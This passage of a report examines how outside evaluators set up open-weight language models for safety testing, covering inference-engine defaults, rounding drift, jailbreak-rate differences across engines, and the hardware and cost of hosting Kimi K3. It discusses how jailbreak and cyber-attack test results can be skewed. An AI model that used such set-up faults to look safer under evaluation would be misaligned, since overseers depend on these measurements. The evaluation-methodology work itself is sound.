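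Documentation is often too thin to reveal such mistakes. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) evaluated 500 Hugging Face models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. About 80% lacked detailed information about the model, its training and its evaluation, and about 88% of model authors overstated their model's performance. If an evaluator gets a lower score than the developer published, either the evaluator's set-up or the published score may be wrong.

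### How many released models fail to run

Poor records make research hard to repeat, but they don't show that the models themselves are hard to run. A researcher may load a popular model with one command and forget to mention the engine, while another may record every package for a model that took three weeks to set up. The second paper would rank higher in Pape and colleagues' survey, although the first model was far easier to test. The survey also includes only papers whose authors got a model to run, so it leaves out evaluators who gave up and had no results to publish.

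In *Bolo*, Li, Petrovic and Park (2026) tried to run 5,444 Hugging Face models using the code in Hugging Face's documentation. The models had above-average download counts and were no larger than 16 gigabytes. On average across tasks such as classifying images or generating text, 69.3% of the models ran. Installing missing packages raised the figure to 88%, so unlisted dependencies explain about three-fifths of the initial failures. AI agents then repaired most of the remaining programs, which brought the figure to 97.3%.

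These early results suggest that most of the popular small models work, and that many of the others need only a missing package. The paper's statement that most models can't be run doesn't fit its figure of 69.3%. The statement may be true of less popular repositories, but the researchers didn't test those with the standard code.

A program that finishes without an error may not have run the right model. Li and colleagues found that some of the agents' programs loaded a different model or printed meaningless text. Their automatic check flagged 91 of 481 programs that ran, and a human expert confirmed that 67 of the 91 were faulty. An evaluator who asks an agent to get a model working should therefore check which weights the program loaded.

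Less popular models may do much worse. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a security study of spam filters, downloaded 33 models from Hugging Face and got only 11 to run. The others had problems such as missing weights, missing configuration or tokenizer files, and custom code that needed an obsolete package. The study's conclusions about downloaded filters therefore rest on a third of the models it selected. With more effort, the researchers might have got more of them to run, for example by borrowing a tokenizer from the model on which a filter was based.

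Studies of automated set-up suggest where the process breaks down. *MADE* (2026) describes a system of AI agents for deploying models, in which missing or unobtainable weights caused half of the failures. Those attempts stopped too early to show whether the later steps would have worked. *DeployBench* (2026) tested AI agents on setting up the software and data behind research papers. Of 181 failed runs, 54.7% passed a general check but failed a second one that looked for the results the particular task should produce. Evaluators who treat a successful start as proof of a correct installation may therefore miss errors.

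Patodiya also looked for models that start but don't work. Of 305 model files in Ollama's official library, seven (2.3%) solved at most six of the 164 programming tasks, although they produced text at normal speed. All seven were heavily quantized versions of models with at most four billion parameters.

None of these studies measures the failure rate for large, newly released language models, the rate that matters most for safety testing. Li and colleagues excluded large models because engines such as vLLM support them well, but that support can take weeks to stabilize, as it did for DeepSeek V4. No one appears to have published a count of how many such models outside evaluators tried and failed to run.

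### When a developer disputes a safety finding

Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model helps with 30% of requests for dangerous biological information, and the developer replies that its own test found 10%. The evaluator may have used the wrong chat template, or the developer may have used a different temperature or revision of the weights. If neither side recorded its set-up, a second evaluator can't tell which explanation is right, and a new test could produce a third result without explaining the difference.

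An evaluator's results may differ from the developer's for innocent reasons. When Pape and colleagues changed only the inference engine, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) against one model varied by 8.9 percentage points. A developer that dislikes a finding can therefore plausibly blame the evaluator's software, whether or not the software caused it. The developer also has the advantage of knowing how it meant the model to run.

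Poor records are common even for the most closely watched models. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 213 published results for GPT-5, whose weights OpenAI has not released, and found that 202 lacked the temperature, the limit on output length or both. The scores that three organizations reported on MATH-500, a mathematics test, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. A reader can't work out the cause of such a gap without the settings. With an open-weight model, a second evaluator can at least rerun the same weights, if the first recorded which revision it used.

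Some safety findings depend less on these records than others. If a model has written a working recipe for a nerve agent, experts can judge the recipe itself, and the developer can't dismiss it because the sampling temperature was unusual. A finding reported as a percentage is easier to dispute. A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability is probably the weakest, since many of the faults described above make a model seem less capable than it is.

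Patodiya's work on Ollama shows what it takes to settle a dispute over whether a model file is defective. Its first version concluded that several files in Ollama's library were defective, because another distributor's files for the same models at the same quantization level worked. A GitHub user reproduced one failure on a different computer with a later version of Ollama, and used the file's digital fingerprint to confirm that it was the same file. The user also suggested another explanation, that the working files had been calibrated, meaning that their maker had used sample text to decide which rounding errors mattered most.

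Patodiya then rebuilt five of the failing files from the original weights without calibration. The weights in all five exactly matched those in Ollama's files, so Ollama's files were not corrupt. Calibration substantially improved four of the five. The models had failed, but the first explanation was wrong. Ollama's pages didn't list the quantization method, so Patodiya had to infer it from the data stored inside the files.

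## How the inference engine changes test results

Two evaluators who run the same weights on the same prompts can get different scores because they use different inference engines. Pape and colleagues, whose survey showed how often papers don't name the engine, also measured in experiments how much the choice of engine affects results.

### Five engines, one set of weights

The researchers compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama with the Transformers library, which served as the reference. They ran five models with 4 billion to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (advanced science), SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

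The researchers kept everything else as similar as they could. Every test in the main experiment ran on one Nvidia H100 GPU, with weights in the 16-bit format FP16. They applied each model's chat template themselves, so that the engines would not format the prompts differently, and sent one prompt at a time. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest score, and averaged the results over twelve random seeds. If the engines had done exactly the same calculations, they would have produced the same answers.

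The largest difference came from DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on R1's output. It solved 78.47% of the GSM8K problems in Transformers but 61.87% in Ollama, a gap of 16.60 percentage points. The table gives the GSM8K accuracy of this model and two others.

| Engine | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
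| Transformers (reference) | 78.47% | 84.23% | 90.83% |
| vLLM | 78.32% | 83.85% | 90.47% |
| SGLang | 78.24% | 84.23% | 90.45% |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | 84.15% | 90.45% |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 84.53% | 90.45% |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 74.30% | 90.75% |

The DeepSeek model scored 61.87% in Ollama with all twelve seeds, so repeating the test would not have revealed the problem. The gap was about as large on a different GPU (17.21 points) and at a temperature of 0.7 (16.30 points).

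A score can also hide changes that cancel out. The researchers therefore calculated a disagreement rate, the share of questions on which an engine's answer differs from the reference answer, whether or not either is correct:

*D* = (1/*N*) Σ 1(*y* ≠ *y*<sub>ref</sub>)

Here *N* is the number of questions, *y* is the engine's answer and *y*<sub>ref</sub> is the answer from Transformers. The term 1(*y* ≠ *y*<sub>ref</sub>) equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match.

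For the DeepSeek model in Ollama, *D* was 27.37%, meaning the answer changed on 361 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. The gap in accuracy was 219 problems. The other 142 changes either cancelled each other out or replaced one wrong answer with another. An evaluator who wants to know which dangerous requests a model will answer needs the individual results as well as the score.

Transformers is a useful reference, but its results aren't necessarily correct. The DeepSeek model solved 20.57% of the LiveCodeBench problems in Transformers and 25.14% in vLLM. No engine was best for every model and benchmark.

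### Hidden defaults

Pape and colleagues traced most of the largest gaps to two defaults that an evaluator could easily miss. One was that Ollama added a start token to prompts, even with its "raw" option switched on. Some models expect this token at the beginning of a prompt, but the researchers' prompts already followed each model's template, so they presumably ended up with two start tokens, which the model would rarely have seen in training. Removing the added token raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score in Ollama from 61.87% to 69.22%.

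LMDeploy added a start token for the same model. Removing it raised the score from 73.54% to 78.24%, the same as in SGLang and llama.cpp.

The other default is a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have recently appeared. Ollama's default is 1.1, so it divides a positive score by 1.1. Suppose the correct next token is "7", with a score of 22, and the runner-up is "9", with a score of 21. If only "7" has appeared recently, its score falls to 20 and the model writes "9". Greedy decoding doesn't prevent this, because the engine applies the penalty before it picks the highest-scoring token. Mathematical reasoning often repeats numbers, so the penalty can cause many errors. Switching it off raised the DeepSeek model's test score from 61.87% to 73.54%.

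The researchers measured the two Ollama corrections separately. For the DeepSeek model, the gains of 7.35 and 11.67 points add up to more than the original gap, so the two faults probably overlap. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains of 8.34 and 1.67 points add up to almost exactly its 9.93-point gap. Neither fault affected Qwen3 4B's overall score on GSM8K. Its template doesn't use a start token, and switching off the penalty didn't change the overall score.

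Limits on output length can distort test results even more. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) listed the defaults that applied in its set-up when the user supplied no settings. vLLM stopped after 16 tokens and Transformers after 20, while Ollama had no limit.

A low limit on output tokens can sharply reduce a model's score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), Qwen3-8B solved 93.18% of the GSM8K problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 0.08% with eight. In a safety test, 16 tokens are enough for a refusal but not for a nerve agent recipe, so a model willing to provide one could look safe.

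Defaults can also mislead researchers studying engines. Masoudian and colleagues compared five software frameworks on three models with 1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters. With greedy decoding, vLLM's results almost exactly matched those from Transformers for the Llama and Gemma models, but differed by an average of 2.5 points for the Qwen model. The researchers attribute this difference to how vLLM does its calculations.

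A repetition penalty may be a better explanation. According to the researchers' list of defaults, Transformers applied a penalty of 1.1 to the Qwen model but not to the other two, while vLLM applied no penalty to any of them. The penalty isn't among the settings the researchers fixed for the greedy test. If it stayed at its default, the two frameworks applied different penalties to the only model on which their results differed.

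### Numerical drift

Engines can produce different answers even when all their settings match, because computers round numbers as they calculate. In ordinary arithmetic, the order in which numbers are added doesn't matter. In FP16 it does. The format can represent 2,048 and 2,050 but not 2,049, which rounds to 2,048. So:

- (2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048, because each 1 disappears in rounding.
- 2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050, because the two 1s make 2 before they meet the larger number.

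A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer. Engines do this with different kernels, small programs that run on a GPU, which may split the same list differently. Most engines in the experiments also use prefix caching by default, which stores the calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. This can split the prompt into different pieces and change the order of addition. llama.cpp and Ollama also keep some running totals in 32 bits, so they round at different points.

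These differences are usually too small to change which token scores highest, but sometimes two tokens are almost tied. FP16 scores between 16 and 32 can differ only in steps of 1/64, so one rounding step can create or break a tie. Engines may also handle exact ties differently. Pape and colleagues found that PyTorch picks the token with the lowest ID number, while LMDeploy's choice depends on which of several parallel calculations finishes first.

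One different token can change the rest of the answer, because the model generates each token based on the earlier ones. Suppose a model receives a dangerous request and, for the first token of its answer, gives "Sorry" a score of 18.016 and "Sure" a score of 18.000. A small rounding difference could reverse their order. The model will probably refuse if its answer begins with "Sorry" and start to help if it begins with "Sure".

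Du, Khan and Zhou (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that near-ties explain most such changes. They ran six models on the same hardware in FP16 and in BF16, another 16-bit format that covers a wider range of numbers less precisely. The output differed on 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. Whether a token changed depended mostly on how close the top two scores were compared with the error in the difference between them. The amount of rounding error built up in earlier layers didn't predict when a token would change.

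Numerical drift changed scores less, and less predictably, than the hidden defaults did. Pape and colleagues switched off prefix caching and other optimizations one at a time. Some changes made no difference to the total score, and the largest difference was 3.54 points, or seven of GPQA's 198 questions. Scores rose in some cases and fell in others. Even when the total stayed the same, some individual answers changed.

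Drift can also occur within a single engine. vLLM can use different attention backends, which are different implementations of the step where a model combines information from earlier tokens. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on 256 GSM8K problems in vLLM with two of them, FlashAttention and FlashInfer, and kept the other settings the same. The generated text differed on 52% of the problems with a 256-token limit and 55% with a 512-token limit. When Verma reran the test with the same backend, the text differed on less than 1% of the problems, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain the result. Switching backends also changed the text on 39% of the problems for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for Mistral-7B.

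Outputs with different text often give the same final answer. With the longer limit, Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% on one backend and 92.6% on the other. The difference is about six problems, too few to show that either backend is better.

Verma's tests of prefix caching are more informative because they cover five sets of 200 problems for each of three models. Turning caching on changed the text of responses to 34% to 47% of problems, but each model's average score moved by less than one point. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of answers changed from correct to wrong, and similar or slightly larger shares changed from wrong to correct. These results are reassuring for mathematics scores but provide little evidence about safety tests, where the wording of a response may itself determine whether it is harmful.

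Batching can also cause drift. Most evaluators send many prompts at once to save time, and the engine processes them in batches. The size of a batch can affect how the kernels divide up their sums. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that this can change a model's output even when the sampling settings stay fixed. Pape and colleagues sent one prompt at a time to avoid the problem.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that output can vary at temperature zero even when people run vLLM or SGLang on their own hardware. The company mainly attributes this to batch size, which changes with the number of requests reaching the server. Willison found this explanation convincing.

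### Jailbreaks and refusals

Pape and colleagues tested two models for jailbreaks in different inference engines, using JailbreakBench, whose standard set lists 100 kinds of harmful behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B complied 2% of the time in every engine. The DeepSeek model's rate ranged from 42.9% in Ollama to 51.8% in vLLM, a difference of 8.9 points. The prompts and model settings were identical, and so were the weights, apart from the conversion to the file format that Ollama and llama.cpp require.

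The spread is smaller without Ollama. The DeepSeek model's rates in the other five engines lie within 4.7 points of each other, including 47.1% in SGLang, 47.3% in LMDeploy, 48.2% in llama.cpp and 48.9% in Transformers. Ollama's lower rate may not mean that the model was safer in any useful sense. The default settings that made the model worse at mathematics could also have made its harmful answers less coherent. The researchers tested their corrections on GSM8K and GPQA but not on JailbreakBench, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

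The results varied little across the twelve seeds, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.3 points. Much of this variation may have come from the scoring, because another language model, GPT-4o mini, judged the responses. In Transformers, for example, the DeepSeek model's mathematics score was identical for every seed, but its jailbreak rate varied.

These small standard deviations show only that the results were repeatable on the same prompts, not how well they would carry over to other prompts. If the test used 100 prompts, a rate near 48% would have a standard error of about five points. The comparison between engines is more precise than this because every engine received the same prompts, but the gain in precision depends on how many individual results changed between engines.

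For example, a net difference of nine would be strong evidence of a real effect if nine responses changed from compliance to refusal and none changed the other way. If 29 changed in one direction and 20 in the other, the difference could easily disappear with a new set of prompts. Comparing the highest and lowest of six results also exaggerates the difference between two typical engines. The test is good evidence that the engine can affect a jailbreak score, but 8.9 points is not a reliable estimate of the usual effect.

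Batching alone seems to have a much smaller effect on refusals. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared how three small models responded to the same prompts under different batch conditions. Automatic scoring found a change on 0.51% of the safety items and 0.14% of the general-ability items.

Most of these changes turned out to be scoring errors. Kadadekar read 63 of the responses that had apparently changed and judged that only 17 showed a real change in behaviour. In many of the others, the model had refused both times, but in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, although it depends on one person's judgement. In a larger test of 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, but that test relied on automatic scoring, so its results may contain similar errors.

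Evaluators can remove at least some of this variation. vLLM can optionally use batch-invariant kernels, which keep the order of addition the same whatever the batch size. Kadadekar reran 55 items whose scores had changed in the original test, and 22 changed again with vLLM's ordinary kernels but none did with the batch-invariant kernels. The test covered only three small models on one type of GPU, so it doesn't show that the option would work as well with other models or GPUs.

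How much the engine affects results appears to depend heavily on the model. Llama 3.1 8B refused almost everything in the jailbreak test, so small changes in its scores rarely affected the outcome. The DeepSeek model complied about half the time and probably had many more borderline cases. Evaluators should therefore worry most about the engine when a model's refusals are inconsistent.

### Comparing two models

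If one evaluator reports a jailbreak rate of 45% for model A in Ollama and another reports 50% for model B in vLLM, the difference doesn't show that model A is safer. The DeepSeek model's jailbreak rate differed by more than five percentage points between the same two engines.

Testing two models in the same engine helps, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a hidden default can lower one model's score more than the other's. Llama 3.1 8B beat the DeepSeek model on GSM8K by 5.8 points in Transformers and by 12.4 points in Ollama. Qwen3 4B's lead over Llama grew from 6.6 points to 16.5. Evaluators therefore need to check what prompt and settings each model received. Repeating the test in a second engine also makes sense when two models have similar scores.

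Repeating every safety test in several engines would take a lot of compute. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) proposes a less compute-intensive check, which estimates how much a model's output differs between two engines and uses this to calculate an upper bound on how much any score in a whole class could change. The paper applies the method to harmful requests in three deployment engines. The bounds are loose for quantized models, so the method is less informative for evaluators who have to compress a model to run it.

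Large differences between models' scores usually remain when the engine changes. Pape and colleagues found that the models ranked in the same order as in Transformers in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA, where Qwen3 4B lost to the DeepSeek model by one question after beating it by five in Transformers. When the researchers changed how LMDeploy handles ties, Qwen3 4B led by five questions again.

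An evaluator who finds that one model complies with 5% of harmful requests and another with 60% can therefore be fairly confident about which is safer, provided the set-up has no serious fault. A difference of a few points needs much more care. So does a fixed limit, such as a requirement that a model comply with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, because a model near the limit could pass in one engine and fail in another.

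It is unclear how far these results apply to the largest models. The largest ones tested had 30 billion parameters, about one-ninetieth as many as Kimi K3. Larger models may give their top token a higher probability and so have fewer near-ties. But they have to run on several GPUs, whose partial results must be added together, and the order of that addition can also vary. The two 30-billion-parameter models provide only limited evidence. Their GSM8K scores varied by less than half a point between engines, but their GPQA scores varied by 5.3 and 3.5 points.

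## Hardware and the work of self-hosting large models

An evaluator who plans to host a large model first has to check whether its weights fit into the memory of the available GPUs. The size of the weights follows a simple rule:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The engine also needs working memory. Much of this goes to the key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for the tokens in every open conversation so that the engine doesn't have to recalculate them. The cache grows with the length of the conversations and the number running at once.

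### Two examples of the memory rule

Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that Moonshot AI released in November 2025, has a trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each, which would take 500 GB. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025) puts the actual size at about 594 GB, probably because some parts of the model use more bits. A server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory, which leaves about 46 GB, or less than 6 GB per GPU, for the cache and everything else.

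Even that margin depends on the engine's settings. The user who ran Kimi K3 in SGLang let the weights and cache take up 85% of each GPU's memory, as the engine's instructions recommend. On eight 80 GB GPUs, 85% is 544 GB, which is less than K2 Thinking's weights. An evaluator would have to raise the limit, and could then run only short conversations or a few at a time.

For Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, the rule gives 1.4 TB. Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, measured the files at 1,560.94 GB. Nvidia's H200 GPU has 141 GB of memory, so holding the files takes twelve H200s instead of the ten the rule implies, before any working memory. One reason for the larger size is that K3's number format, MXFP4, adds an 8-bit scaling factor to each block of 32 weights, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight. Another is that only part of the model uses MXFP4,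 which Nvidia lists for the model's experts.

Experts are sub-networks within a layer. K3 chooses 16 of 896 experts for each token, so only about 104 billion of its parameters are active at a time. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need different experts. For example, the 375-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models unrelated to Moonshot AI's, stores 706 GiB of weights but reads only 47 GiB at each step. A 32-billion-parameter model in the same family, which has no experts, reads more.

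GPUs usually come in servers of eight, so running K3 on H200s takes at least two servers. In the user's report on Hugging Face, the weights took up 102.75 GB of each GPU, and the engine had 7.95 GB left for the cache. The cache could hold 308,608 tokens across all conversations, less than a third of the million tokens that K3 can in principle handle in a single conversation. That is easily enough to test refusals with short prompts, but it might not be enough to test several agents with long histories.

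Lambda, a cloud computing company, got K3 working on sixteen of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. The table compares Lambda's set-up with others that are recommended or have worked.

| Source | Hardware for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 64 or more accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) |
| NVIDIA | 32 H200s, or 16 GB200s or GB300s |
| Lambda | 16 B200s |
| User on Hugging Face | 16 H200s |
| vLLM | At least 8 GB300s |

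Moonshot AI's figure is much higher because it is meant for running the model efficiently, which matters to a company with thousands of customers. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) treats the figure as a footnote rather than a plan to follow. The guide is for people renting GPUs, but the working set-ups support its point. An evaluator who took Moonshot AI's advice as a minimum could give up on a model that runs on a quarter of the hardware.

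### Running one model on several servers

An engine can divide a model across GPUs in three main ways. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within each layer, so the GPUs have to combine their partial results many times for every token. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a different set of layers, and each group passes its results to the next. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different GPUs and sends each token to the experts selected for it. Lambda used tensor parallelism within each server and pipeline parallelism between the two servers.

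All three methods depend on a fast network. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 in 192 configurations with different server layouts, networks and ways of dividing the model. Communication accounted for 89.4% of the average simulated completion time, though that average includes configurations that a good engineer would avoid. The slowest configuration took more than fifteen times as long as the fastest (3.55 seconds against 0.23). A university that owns sixteen suitable GPUs may therefore find K3 very slow if an ordinary network connects them. Lambda's instructions require InfiniBand or RoCE, which are specialized high-speed connections.

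The engine also has to support the chosen method for the particular model and GPU. With tensor parallelism in vLLM, the user with H200s found that K3's weights took up 130.2 GB on each of sixteen GPUs instead of the expected 98 GB. Doubling the number of GPUs should have halved that figure but only reduced it to 127.3 GB. The user concluded that the engine was copying a large part of the model to every GPU instead of dividing it. Adding pipeline parallelism solved the memory problem, but the engine crashed later in start-up.

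SGLang needed two fixes. The user had to specify which network connection each server should use. The user also had to give each of the sixteen processes its own folder, because they were compiling the same small programs into a shared one and interfering with each other's files. Lambda reports that on B200s, the servers deadlock without certain settings the first time they try to exchange results, each waiting indefinitely for the other. A safety researcher with no experience of computing clusters could spend days fixing any one of these faults.

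K3 was also hard for the engines' own developers to support. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) says that with the new design, "most of a serving stack's assumptions break somewhere". For example, an ordinary KV cache adds an entry for each token, but part of K3 keeps a running state that it overwrites as it goes. SGLang's developers worked with Moonshot AI and NVIDIA to have support ready the day the weights came out, but according to the user, SGLang's instructions still marked its H200 settings as unverified the next day.

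Evaluators with older GPUs face extra work. The user notes that most official instructions for K3 assume Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the B200 and B300. One setting that vLLM recommended for the H200's generation produced an error message about requiring Blackwell. Dell's Hugging Face portal lists only a B300 server as compatible. Nvidia has instructions for H200s, but only with vLLM, the engine that had failed for the user.

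The choice of GPU can also change the calculations. H200s can't multiply MXFP4 numbers directly, so SGLang converts the weights to 16 bits as it runs and uses 16-bit activations. Moonshot AI trained K3 to work with 8-bit activations, which Blackwell chips can use. Two evaluators with identical files may therefore get slightly different results if one uses H200s and the other uses Blackwell chips.

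Some tests may be impossible even after the model is running. NVIDIA warns that its set-ups for K3 don't support requests for log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token, and that such requests can crash some of the set-ups. An evaluator might want these numbers to find out how close a model came to complying with a prompt it refused.

### The cost of a safety test

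The rental cost of a test is the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours of use and the hourly price per GPU. Prices depend on the chip, the provider and the length of the contract, so GPU-hours are a more stable measure.

If an evaluator sends 1,000 harmful requests to K3, collects five answers to each and allows 2,000 tokens per answer, including the reasoning, the model has to generate 10 million tokens. Lambda's sixteen B200s produced 298 output tokens per second, so the test would take 9.3 hours, or 149 GPU-hours. The sixteen H200s reached 147 tokens per second and would need about 303 GPU-hours. Both estimates are probably too high, because Lambda measured speed with prompts of 8,192 tokens, far longer than most harmful requests, and the H200s' output speed was still rising as the number of simultaneous requests increased.

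At $15 per million, the same 10 million tokens cost $150 through Moonshot AI's API. At Lambda's speed, renting the hardware would be cheaper than using the API only if a B200 cost less than about $1 an hour. Hosting companies can charge so little because they share each GPU among many customers, while an evaluator pays for the whole machine even when it is idle.

Setting up the model can easily cost more than the test. Three eight-hour days of fixing errors on sixteen GPUs would use 384 GPU-hours. NVIDIA says the download can also take several hours and the first start tens of minutes. An evaluator can save money by downloading the files before renting the GPUs, but most of the faults described above appear only when the GPUs are running.

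Tests of agents use far more tokens. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave each model ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. If K3 used all one billion tokens at Lambda's combined input and output speed of 1,492 tokens per second, the test would take almost eight days and about 2,980 GPU-hours.

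Caching could greatly reduce that figure, because an agent resends most of its history to the model at every step. Moonshot AI reports that its API can reuse more than 90% of the input in coding work. If an evaluator's engine could skip 90% of the tokens and the rest had the same mix of input and output as in Lambda's test, the total would fall to about 300 GPU-hours. But Lambda limited conversations to 49,152 tokens, and a long attack could exceed that.

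UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' API prices, one 100-million-token attempt would cost $46 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It warns that its real costs may have differed because it didn't use the developers' own services. Broad capability tests are also affordable through an API. Artificial Analysis spent $356 running its set of benchmarks on K2 Thinking, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) puts the figure for K3 at $2,437. Evaluators who self-host large models are therefore mostly paying for control over the set-up and access to the weights.

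### Compressing a model to fit smaller hardware

An evaluator who can't afford enough GPUs can quantize the model further. The large K2-Horizon model takes up 706 GiB (758 GB) at 16 bits, too much for eight 80 GB GPUs. Its experts hold 97% of the parameters, so storing only those in FP8, an 8-bit format, reduces the total to about 390 GB. That version matched the original's average score on three benchmarks covering instruction-following, mathematics and programming. Also converting the attention and other shared layers saved only another 6 GiB and made the model less accurate. Two copies labelled "FP8" can therefore differ in quality, so evaluators should record which parts of the model they compressed.

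None of the three benchmarks measures refusals, which rounding errors can also change. A compressed model could keep the original model's mathematics score and still refuse different requests than the original does.

K3 poses a particular problem because its published weights are already at 4 bits. Moonshot AI included rounding to 4 bits in the later stages of training to adapt the model to it. A 2-bit copy would be about 700 GB and fit on one server with eight H200s, but K3 was not trained with 2-bit rounding.

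Whether a test of that copy is valid depends on what the evaluator wants to show. If the copy writes a working cyberattack, the original can almost certainly do so too, and anyone else with one such server could use the copy to do the same. If the copy fails, the compression may be the cause. A refusal rate measured on the copy applies only to the copy, but it is still useful if many people are likely to use that version.

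### How CAISI checked its set-up for DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has enough resources to run very large models itself. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200 and B200 GPUs in the cloud. It followed DeepSeek's recommendations for temperature, top-p, the system prompt and the limits on conversation and output length. It also set the model's reasoning to the maximum and kept earlier reasoning in the conversation.

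CAISI then checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, the set of 198 difficult science questions, to rule out errors in its set-up. This is a sensible test because the questions require a long chain of sound reasoning, so a damaged weight file, a badly wrong chat template or a low output limit would probably reduce the score noticeably. Benchmark scores can also reveal smaller mistakes. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without an answer format that Z.ai recommends.

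However, 198 questions can't reveal every fault. CAISI later reported a score of 90.4% for V4 Pro, with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. A fault that lowered the score by two points could easily go unnoticed.

The check also covers only single answers to single questions, which is all GPQA-Diamond requires. It would miss a broken tool-call parser or a template that drops parts of a longer conversation. The faulty Kimi K2 template that hid previous tool calls would not have affected a GPQA-Diamond score. The check also provides little evidence about refusals. If a developer has published an inflated score, a correct set-up will appear faulty.

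These limits matter for CAISI's main finding that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. Much of the disagreement comes from tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. In two of these tests, the model works as an agent. It rewrites programs in another language in PortBench and attempts 285 hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond. The GPQA-Diamond result doesn't show that tool use worked correctly in these tests.

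CAISI's conclusion is still plausible. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek could choose which scores to publish. V4 Pro also did relatively badly on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. But reproducing one of DeepSeek's agent scores would have been a stronger check. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets.

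Even CAISI didn't run everything. It estimated V4 Pro's 32% score on the hacking challenges from a subset of the results.

In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI used the same method to check a quantized model. It ran the FP8 version, which Z.ai seemed to offer its users, and reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics test, AIME 2026. It couldn't do the same for refusals because Z.ai had published no results on safeguards. Kimi K3's model page also lists many benchmarks but no refusal test. Outside evaluators therefore have no reference score for the behaviour that many of them most want to measure.

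An evaluator could check a K3 set-up against the model's published GPQA-Diamond score of 93.5%, but would first have to find the right settings. Moonshot AI's release announcement gives a top-p of 1.0 for all its K3 results, but the model page gives 0.95 for GPQA-Diamond and other single-step tasks.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

On July 23, 2026, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks, a week after the model became available through Moonshot AI's own services. They ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

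The assessment doesn't explain what those specifics were. It shows that hosting arrangements can limit even government evaluators, but it isn't evidence that the two institutes downloaded the model and failed to run it, because it appeared four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights. CAISI had tested an earlier, smaller model, K2 Thinking, on software engineering, science and mathematics as well as cyberattacks when Moonshot AI released it.

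The institutes reported two tests of K3's abilities. In the simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. In ExploitBench, a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The institutes based their overall estimate of K3's cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, which they say made the estimate less certain than those for other models.

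A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much precision a small benchmark loses. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen tasks, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 41 tasks, a score of 32% has a margin of error of 14 percentage points, so it is compatible with a true rate of about 18% to 46%. With 350 tasks, slightly more than ExploitBench and the 285 hacking challenges combined, the margin is 5 points.

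The 14-point figure is an approximate upper bound because ExploitBench gives partial credit, and partial-credit scores usually vary less than pass-or-fail scores with the same average. Each task has up to 16 stages, from triggering the faulty code to taking full control of the program. CAISI's standard error for GLM-5.2 on this benchmark was 0.9 points, whereas pass-or-fail scoring would give about 6.4.

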